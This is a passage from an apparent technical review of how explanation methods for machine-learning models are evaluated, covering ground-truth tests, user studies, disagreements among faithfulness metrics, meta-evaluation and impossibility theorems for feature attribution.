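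They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. No explanation method led participants who were unaware of the planted signals to clearly reject the flawed models. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV, which measures a model's response to a user-supplied concept, rejected the models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and gives a more optimistic assessment of whether some methods can reveal an unknown shortcut.

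### Whether artificial models predict real ones

Lee and Wong acknowledge that a method's performance on small hand-built networks may not predict its performance on real ones, and their results support this concern. In the conflicting-features test, Shapley sampling had less than a third of DeepLIFT's error on the hand-built networks, but slightly more error than DeepLIFT on the trained ones. Lee and Wong speculate that trained networks spread a conflict over many neurons, so the gradients are less likely to vanish.

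They reply that only synthetic models are guaranteed to behave as expected, that conflicts and interactions between features also occur in medicine and finance, and that the benchmark includes trained models for comparison. They don't claim to offer a definitive ranking.

The first reply is the strongest. If a method fails on a hand-built model, the evaluator knows that the model did not cause the failure, and the Captum fault shows how useful that can be. The second is weaker, because a network can represent the same conflict in many ways, and the results depended on which representation it used. These tests can therefore give a developer a definite failure to investigate, but a good score is only weak evidence that a method will work on a large network.

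### The choice of baseline

The ground truth also depends on how the evaluator defines removing a feature. The word "delicious" contributes 2 to the restaurant model's score compared with a review that has no scoring words. If half of all reviews contain the word, it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 compared with an average review. Both answers are right, but a method that gives one will look wrong to an evaluator who expects the other.

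Lee and Wong reply that most attribution methods already measure contributions from a baseline, so the ground truth should too, and that people usually regard 0 as neutral. Captum's DeepLIFT also uses 0 as its default baseline. Because 0 is not a valid input in the tests of AND and OR, Lee and Wong compare a true output with a case in which every input is false, and a false output with one in which every input is true. Kundaje Lab describes the choice of baseline as an open problem and says that it depends on the question the user wants to ask.

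Even with a baseline of 0, the order in which the evaluator removes features can change the ground truth. The conflicting-features test removes the partner first, so in the earlier example the feature gets 3 and the partner gets -3. The interaction test removes the ordinary feature first. Its formula would give both features 0 in the same example, because removing a feature that the partner has already cancelled changes nothing. The gradient-based methods also give both features 0, so they would be exactly right by the interaction test's formula but wrong by the conflicting-features test's. Exact Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 1.5 and -1.5, and would be wrong by both formulas. This probably explains much of why gradient-based methods did better than Shapley sampling in the interaction test and worse in the conflicting-features test on hand-built models.

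Belaid and colleagues exclude any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. A similar rule would cast doubt on using the conflict test to rank methods, but it would not affect the test that exposed the Captum fault, because a feature that never changes the probabilities should get 0 regardless of the baseline or the order in which features are removed.

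## Testing whether people can use an explanation

An explanation can match the ground truth exactly and still not help the person reading it. The three user-dependent properties in Beckh and colleagues' process concern this kind of failure: compactness, plausibility and usability. Evaluators can measure the first two without running a new study for every explanation method, but testing usability normally requires observing people as they work.

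### Compactness

Beckh and colleagues suggest measuring compactness by counting chunks, the items that a reader takes in as single units, instead of words or features. They cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who estimates that people can hold about four chunks in working memory. A chunk might be a word in a text or all the pixels of one object in an image, so a heatmap that highlights 5,000 pixels of a cat's ear could count as one chunk.

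The same explanation can pass the test with one reader and fail it with another, because the count depends on expertise. For example, the explanation for a model's pneumonia diagnosis might list a fever, a cough, low oxygen, crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. An experienced doctor may recognize these as one familiar pattern, but a patient sees five separate facts, one more than the limit. The evaluator has to decide who the readers are before counting.

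### Plausibility

One way to measure plausibility is to ask people which parts of an input matter and compare their answers with the explanation. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan built a benchmark for this from 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten online workers marked each one, outlining the areas of a photograph that best represented the object or selecting the words that conveyed a text's topic or sentiment. Each part of the input got a score based on how many workers chose it. The researchers compared a heatmap with these scores by putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the absolute differences.

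Suppose six out of ten readers mark "delicious" in the restaurant review, nine mark "fair" and one marks "somewhat", so the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. Removing the signs and dividing each explanation by its largest value turns explanation A (2, 1, -0.5) into (1, 0.5, 0.25) and explanation B (1, 2, 0) into (0.5, 1, 0). The average gap from the readers' scores is 0.32 for A and 0.10 for B, so B is more plausible to them, although it is wrong about every word.

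Mohseni and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate GradCAM heatmaps for photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the overlap scores, so overlap accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the researchers measured overlap with the animal's outline instead of the workers' markings. Raters were harsher when a heatmap missed part of the animal than when it spilled into the background. The researchers call this a bias, which assumes that the two errors are equally bad, an assumption a reader could reasonably dispute.

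Evaluators can also write expectations as rules, such as Beckh and colleagues' suggestion that "the" should not be part of an explanation. An evaluator might draw 60 reviews at random and count a violation whenever "the" is among the three highest-ranked words. Such a rule works for many text models, whereas marked examples are useful only for the task they were marked for.

A poor result on either kind of test doesn't show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. In an early version of the benchmark, Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, compared LIME's explanations of an image classifier with people's markings on 100 photographs. LIME had a precision of 0.39, meaning that most of what it highlighted lay outside the areas people had marked. They attributed this to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions,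 but didn't check whether the classifier was using those regions, which it may have been. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites evidence that models that answer questions about pictures don't seem to use the same parts of a picture as people do. A faithful heatmap of such a model would overlap poorly with people's markings.

Rules can mislead in the same way, so Beckh and colleagues treat a failed plausibility check on a faithful explanation as information about the model. For example, one of their rules concerns replacing adjectives with synonyms. When "delicious" becomes "tasty", a faithful explanation of the restaurant model must lower the attribution from 2 to 0, because the model gives "tasty" no value. The explanation breaks the rule, but the engineer should fix the model's vocabulary, not the explanation method.

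### Predicting what the model will do

Beckh and colleagues call usability the most elusive of the three properties because it also depends on the interface, the user's comfort with technology and what the user wants to know. They suggest measuring how long people take to do a task and how often they succeed, with and without the explanation. Time alone is hard to interpret, since people who finish sooner may have understood the explanation quickly or stopped checking the model's work.

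A common task is to predict the model's output. If an explanation has taught people how the model works, they should predict it better. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this is easy to test badly. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's predicted probability, so anybody who sees the explanation of an input can simply read off the answer. Their forward simulation test avoids this:

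1. Participants study 16 inputs with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input and the model's prediction, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input. They do this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. In the forward test, the model is wrong on half the inputs, so participants cannot succeed just by giving the right answer themselves.

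Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME and Anchors, the students used Prototype, which shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary, which shows edits that would flip the prediction. Composite combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points:

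| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | -2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | -1.9 | 5.3 | -0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | -2.1 | 7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways. Only LIME on income and Prototype in the counterfactual test gave statistically significant gains. These gains are weak evidence, because 20 comparisons can be expected to produce about one significant result by chance. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may have helped by amounts too small for the study to detect.

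In one failure, Anchors explained a positive rating with the single word "bittersweet". The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no way to tell what the model would do.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a student would get the counterfactual question right. Composite was among the highest-rated methods for both kinds of data but produced no clear gain.

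### Deciding with the model's help

People usually want a model's help with a decision and don't need to predict its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied such decisions in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. The formula was the model itself, so it was necessarily a faithful explanation.

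In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this number corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a typical American level, had similar results.

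The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The two-feature formula again made no significant difference to how far people followed the model, but this time seeing a formula did not make them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms also removed the disadvantage of seeing a formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they did not notice that the apartment was unusual.

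The results are also relevant to compactness. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices. This fits a limit of about four chunks, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. The longer formula also subtracted money for extra rooms, which may have confused people regardless of its length.

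### Stand-in tasks and stated preferences

Predicting a model's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas somebody making a real decision can ignore it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this matters. Participants saw pictures of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. One group predicted the AI's decision, and another group judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help.

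| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Judging the meal (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI went wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI went wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred similar meals in the prediction task, so a designer who relied on that task would have chosen them. Asking people doing the real task would have led the designer to choose ingredients instead, even though ingredients left those people much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

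They suspect that people judging meals found the ingredient lists tiring to check and relied on the AI instead. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as telling people the true fat content when they were predicting the AI. In a smaller study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred similar meals as explanations, as people in the prediction task had. Thinking aloud is a standard method for observing users, but it may have changed the result by making people pay more attention to the explanations.

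Explanations helped overall. People judging meals were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% when the recommendations came with explanations. But the simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had always agreed with it.

### Explanations from language models

A recent study suggests that explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 volunteers could predict the answers of GPT-4, an old model, to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose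 only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's answers. With explanations, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and some of that gain may come from looking at the question again. Explanations also misled some people. One volunteer read that mail carriers had been compared with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

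Since studies with people are expensive, some researchers use a second model instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one to predict the original model's outputs and measures how much explanations improve its accuracy. The paper justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are.

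Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. Explanations improved language models' predictions by an average of 15 to 32 percentage points across the full set of tests, and people's predictions by 2 points on a smaller set. On the questions people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no guesses.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) identify a likely reason why stand-ins can mislead in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, and chose the cases so that each classifier was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that always gave the right answer would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, stand-ins that knew only the task and the category names matched it more than 70% of the time. Adding explanations made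 little difference. The stand-ins seemed to be solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1" created another problem. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method. They recommend using such a dummy as a baseline and including more cases in which the classifier is wrong. These precautions make the scores easier to interpret, but they can't show that people would benefit from the same explanations.

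### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues put the share of papers that test explanations with people at 0.7%, but their search left out some common phrases, including "user study", "human study" and "participants". A paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 30 participants" could therefore count as having no human evaluation.

The papers that Suh and colleagues did read provide firmer evidence. Of the 237 relevant papers with matching phrases, 109 did not test their explanations with people. Of the 128 that did, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked whether an explanation was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse one.

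Even better-designed studies often don't test explanations in real use. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) classified 69% of the studies it reviewed as tests of general ideas about explanations and only 7% as focused on a particular application. Most of the general tests used invented scenarios. Researchers commonly recruited online workers instead of the intended users.

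### Whether user studies should have the final say

Suh and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard. They argue that an explanation is meant to communicate something, so researchers have to confirm that somebody understood it. They add that no pharmaceutical company would sell a drug based only on biological theory and trials in mice. They allow an exception for some scientific work, where experts can check a discovery directly.

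Beckh and colleagues require an explanation to pass the checks against the model before it is tested with users, on the grounds that user studies reward persuasive explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. A study that measured only trust would have favoured the misleading explanations.

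This objection is strongest against studies that ask people what they trust or prefer. It is weaker against studies that measure whether people catch the model's mistakes, although Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, could do well in those too. Tests of faithfulness, in turn, don't measure whether an explanation helps people. The apartment formula was a perfectly faithful account of the model, but it made people worse at spotting an error, which only an experiment with people could have revealed. The comparison with drugs also supports checking faithfulness first, since companies test a drug in the laboratory before giving it to patients.

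## Whether the tests measure the properties they name

A metric can give a precise score without measuring the property it is named after. The deletion test, infidelity and ROAD are all meant to measure faithfulness, but they calculate it in different ways and often rank explanation methods differently. Testing the metrics themselves, called meta-evaluation, is difficult because without known correct explanations, nobody can check directly whether a faithfulness score measures faithfulness.

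### One property, several rankings

Suppose a new model scores restaurant reviews. It gives a review 0.8 if it contains "delicious", "superb" or both, and adds 0.2 if it contains "cheap", so a review with all three words scores 1. In one explanation of this score, the most important word is "delicious", and in another it is "cheap".

| Word named | Score with that word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
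|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| cheap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks "delicious" above "cheap" and comprehensiveness ranks them the other way round, though neither metric is wrong. "Delicious" alone produces most of the score, but removing it would not lower the score because the review also contains "superb".

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can reverse each other's rankings. It breaks a metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The general requirement that an explanation be faithful doesn't settle these choices, so two metrics can disagree even if both are accurate.

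Such disagreement is common in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations written in ordinary language. On one set of questions, the metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two coin tosses would. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across the four language models.

### Reliability from one image to the next

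Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. Consistency is necessary, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures the right trait. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and produced heatmaps for 10,000 test images using four explanation methods and an edge detector. They then scored the heatmaps in three ways: removing the most important pixels first, removing the least important pixels first, and changing single pixels and correlating each pixel's attribution with the change in the output.

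The two orders of removal gave opposite rankings. When Tomsett and colleagues filled the removed pixels with the average colour, gradient × input ranked first in one order and last in the other. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first. It gives low importance to large patches of even colour, and painting over those patches removes little information that the network uses.

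They measured consistency between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method with a better average score could therefore easily do worse on the next image, so the average is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular heatmap. This inconsistency doesn't prove that the metrics are at fault, since a method may be more faithful on some images than on others.

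The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. The correlation between the single-pixel scores and the scores for removing important pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. Scores for the two orders of removal had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. Because a large drop is good in one order and bad in the other, these positive correlations mean that a heatmap that did well by one measure tended to do badly by the other, unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention doing.

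They tested only one network and concluded that metrics *can* be unreliable. Later researchers have reused their checks. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of them to new metrics for heatmaps. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues tested eight metrics for explanations of a model's uncertainty. Most ranked the explanation methods consistently from one input to the next, so low reliability is not inevitable.

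### A comparison of 20 metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, present LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics are for faithfulness, six for robustness (mostly continuity) and three for complexity. LATEC covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three models for each, and includes 326,790 heatmaps. On images, some methods had these faithfulness ranks out of 17:

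| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| LRP | 12 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 16 |

A researcher who wanted to promote LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, could report its scores on pixel flipping and ROAD, while a critic could report its score on sufficiency. Both could truthfully say they had measured faithfulness with an established metric.

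Klein and colleagues then checked whether a method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. For occlusion, input × gradient, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of GradCAM), the ranks clearly varied less in only about 27% of the image tests. For KernelSHAP and two other relatives of SHAP, they did so in a large majority. The choice of dataset or model had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

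Metrics can agree with one another and still be wrong. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, and they gave high complexity scores to the heatmaps of GradCAM and similar methods. To Klein and colleagues, those heatmaps looked simpler than most because they highlight one or two compact regions. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one solid patch. Counting chunks, as Beckh and colleagues suggest, could reverse that result. Klein and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, which is reasonable evidence here because complexity is supposed to reflect how easily people can take in a heatmap.

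They recommend ranking the methods on each of many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. By this standard, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. The average rank still depends on which metrics are included. At least six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or insert features in order of importance, so the average partly counts the same evidence several times.

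### Disturbing the metrics on purpose

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing a metric without knowing the right explanations. They assume that a sound metric should barely react to a trivial disturbance and should react clearly to a severe one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Explain a set of images with several methods, and score the explanations with the metric.
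2. Make a minor disturbance that leaves the model's predicted class unchanged. For example, add noise of at most 0.001 to every pixel, or multiply every weight in the network by a random number very close to 1.
3. Make a disruptive disturbance that changes the predicted class, using much larger noise.
4. Produce and score new explanations after each disturbance, and repeat this several times.
5. Calculate the four numbers below, each between 0 and 1, and average them.

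| | After a minor disturbance | After a disruptive disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Average p-value of a test for a difference from the original scores | 1 minus that p-value |
| Rankings | Share of ranks that stay the same | Share of explanations whose scores get worse |

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two for each of five groups of properties. The table gives results for six of them on ImageNet. Where it gives two figures, one comes from disturbing the images and the other from disturbing the network.

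| Metric | Overall score | Ranks that stayed the same | Scores that got worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 71%, 72% | 57%, 86% |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 97%, 95% | 72%, 54% |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 92%, 90% | 43%, 50% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 94%, 92% | 45%, 2% |
| Pointing Game | 0.54 | 90%, 94% | 20%, 3% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 34%, 33% | 47%, 55% |

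Hedström and colleagues used faithfulness correlation to rank three explanation methods on ImageNet. After a disturbance too small to change any prediction, the metric's new ranking matched its old one no better than a random shuffle would, which leaves a third of the ranks unchanged on average. The metric removes random groups of pixels, so some of this variation may come from its sampling, and larger samples might reduce it.

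The Pointing Game checks whether a heatmap's highest-ranked pixel lies on the object in the picture. If the object fills most of the picture, almost any heatmap passes, including one from a badly damaged network.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. If a disturbance causes no systematic change in a metric's scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5. A metric whose scores vary only slightly and at random would therefore average about 0.5 out of 1 on the first number, and most of the ten metrics did score around 0.5. So a realistic maximum for the overall score is closer to 0.88 than to 1.

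It is also debatable whether a faithfulness score should get worse after a disruption. If someone scrambles the original restaurant model's word values, a method that reads them off is still completely faithful to the model, so its infidelity is 0 both before and after. MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score against the metric, although the score is correct.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, so a good result in MetaQuantus doesn't establish that a metric measures what its name suggests. A poor result on minor disturbances is more informative, because a ranking that trivial noise can reverse is no basis for choosing an explanation method.

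### Choosing the settings to get a result

Most faithfulness metrics have settings, such as how many pixels to remove at a time and what to replace them with. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that an evaluator can pick a winner by choosing among settings that researchers commonly use. They measured the area under the deletion curve for LRP, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, and allowed three step sizes, three kinds of filling and the option of rescaling the attributions. They then searched these 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method. These are the results for small chest X-rays, where a lower number is better:

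| Settings | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first in at least one row. The last two rows are so similar that the order of gradients and KernelSHAP may be due to chance, since two of the three fillings are random noise. LRP, though, went from first place to last by a wide margin. On pictures of digits, replacing noise with blurring alone moved LRP from last place to first. But on ImageNet, gradients stayed slightly ahead whichever method Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to favour.

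They propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41 across the four datasets. The standard deviations were 0.14 to 0.31, so the averages hardly separate LRP from KernelSHAP. The approach needs a lot of computing, and somebody still has to decide which settings are acceptable.

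A property test requires the settings to be fixed before anyone sees the results, which prevents this kind of search but doesn't show that the settings were right.

An explanation method can also exploit a metric. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) points out that a method could do well on deletion by selecting the pixels whose removal makes a picture look most unnatural, whether or not the model relied on them. The unnatural inputs that critics of deletion already object to can therefore raise a method's score, and a developer who keeps adjusting a method to improve that score may produce this behavior without intending to.

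### A theorem about completeness and linearity

Even a test that measures its property perfectly may not help the user. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for explanation methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable:

- Completeness, as before, means that the attributions add up to the change from a baseline output, which may be an average over many inputs.
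- Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a limited distance from its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise their score, and a doctor might ask whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

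The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Now take any two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as a rising score and a falling one, and any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

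specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models with the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so their sum is also 1.

A simple case shows why. Two lenders' models use only income, and their scores follow straight lines between these points:

| Income (thousands) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
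|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is an income of 0. Both models return 0.60 for the applicant and 0.20 for the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.40 under both. But a small raise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt them under Model 2, so the attribution alone cannot show whether a raise would help. If Model 1 instead returned 0.60 for an income of 0, the attribution would be 0, even though the model's outputs for incomes near 50,000 would be unchanged.

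The general proof likewise starts with any behaviour near the input, then changes the model's behaviour farther away to make the attribution equal any chosen number. For models with several features, linearity reduces the problem to one feature.

The gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is 0.01 under Model 1 and -0.01 under Model 2. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients reliably indicate whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input, though how small depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes.

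The theorem concerns the worst case. Real lenders seldom use models like Model 2, and training may rule out the functions that the proof needs. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't exclude this possibility, and they offer two further results. For a simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

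The image results are less relevant to how people use heatmaps, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions.

Despite the theorem, the attribution of 0.40 correctly measures how much better the applicant scores than somebody with no income, but the applicant asked a different question. An evaluator could test SHAP for completeness on thousands of inputs, find no violations, and still not know whether SHAP is suitable for advising applicants. Each entry in a list of desirable properties therefore needs to be justified by what the user wants to find out.

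*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, as the "delicious" and "food" models did, so a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces another. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many trained models. The resulting ranking is more stable but no longer separates the correlated features.

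### Matching the metric to the question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's question precisely and testing it directly. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, an evaluator can try random values of that feature and see whether the output changes. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, n tries over a range of δ detect a reaction of size ε with a probability of at least

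1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

This calculation has the same form as the one for how many random cases are needed to reveal a fault. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each try succeeds at least 40% of the time, so five tries give at least a 92% chance of one success. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 tries are needed for a probability of over 90%.

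The law sometimes helps define what a test should measure. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposal for selecting these reasons, which was to compare notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley-type contribution of the reasons they list. They argue that evaluators should justify each choice in a metric by the form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purpose of disclosure. These considerations supported some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

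When the setting doesn't determine which metric to use, evaluators can report several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using dissimilar metrics and reporting where they disagree. Tomsett and colleagues add that anyone who proposes a metric should compare it directly with earlier ones, try different settings, and look for ways to trick it.

Gipiškis and Kurasova turn much of this advice into a form, the evaluation card, for authors to publish with each new metric. They based it on problems they found in eleven surveys of the field. It has twelve fields, and they filled in an example for the deletion test:

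| Field | Entry for the deletion test, in brief |
|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target properties | Faithfulness |
| Grounding level | Functionally-grounded, with no human participants |
| Evaluation context | Attributions for single predictions on images or text |
| Assumptions | Removing important features lowers the output, and the filling doesn't disrupt the model |
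| Implementation available? | Yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | Highly sensitive to the choice of filling |
| Gaming risk | Selecting features whose removal makes the input unnatural |
| Known failure cases | Strongly correlated features |
| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness, and often used with insertion |
| Disagreement handling | Prefer deletion to insertion when the purpose is to find features the model needs |
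| Limitations | May measure how the model copes with missing data, so not for use alone |

The example reverses the direction of the deletion score in two places. Under gaming risk, it says a method could get a "high" score by making the model's confidence drop, but a drop in confidence makes the area under the curve smaller, and a smaller area is better for deletion. Under correlated features, it warns that the score may be too low if the model can fall back on a feature that is still in place, but the output would then stay high and the area would be too large.

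None of the card's twelve fields is for stating whether a high or a low score is better, and adding one would probably have exposed the mistake. The card also describes only the metric, so documenting a whole property test would require adding the exact settings, the rule for drawing cases, and the threshold or baseline for comparison.

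## Where property tests have been applied

Researchers have tested named properties of explanations on climate data, hospital records, factory sensors and language models. They call this evaluation, benchmarking, sanity checks or hypothesis testing rather than "property testing", but their studies have most of its parts: a property, a metric, a way of drawing cases, and often a baseline. The studies usually lack a threshold for deciding whether a method is good enough.

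### Software that runs the tests

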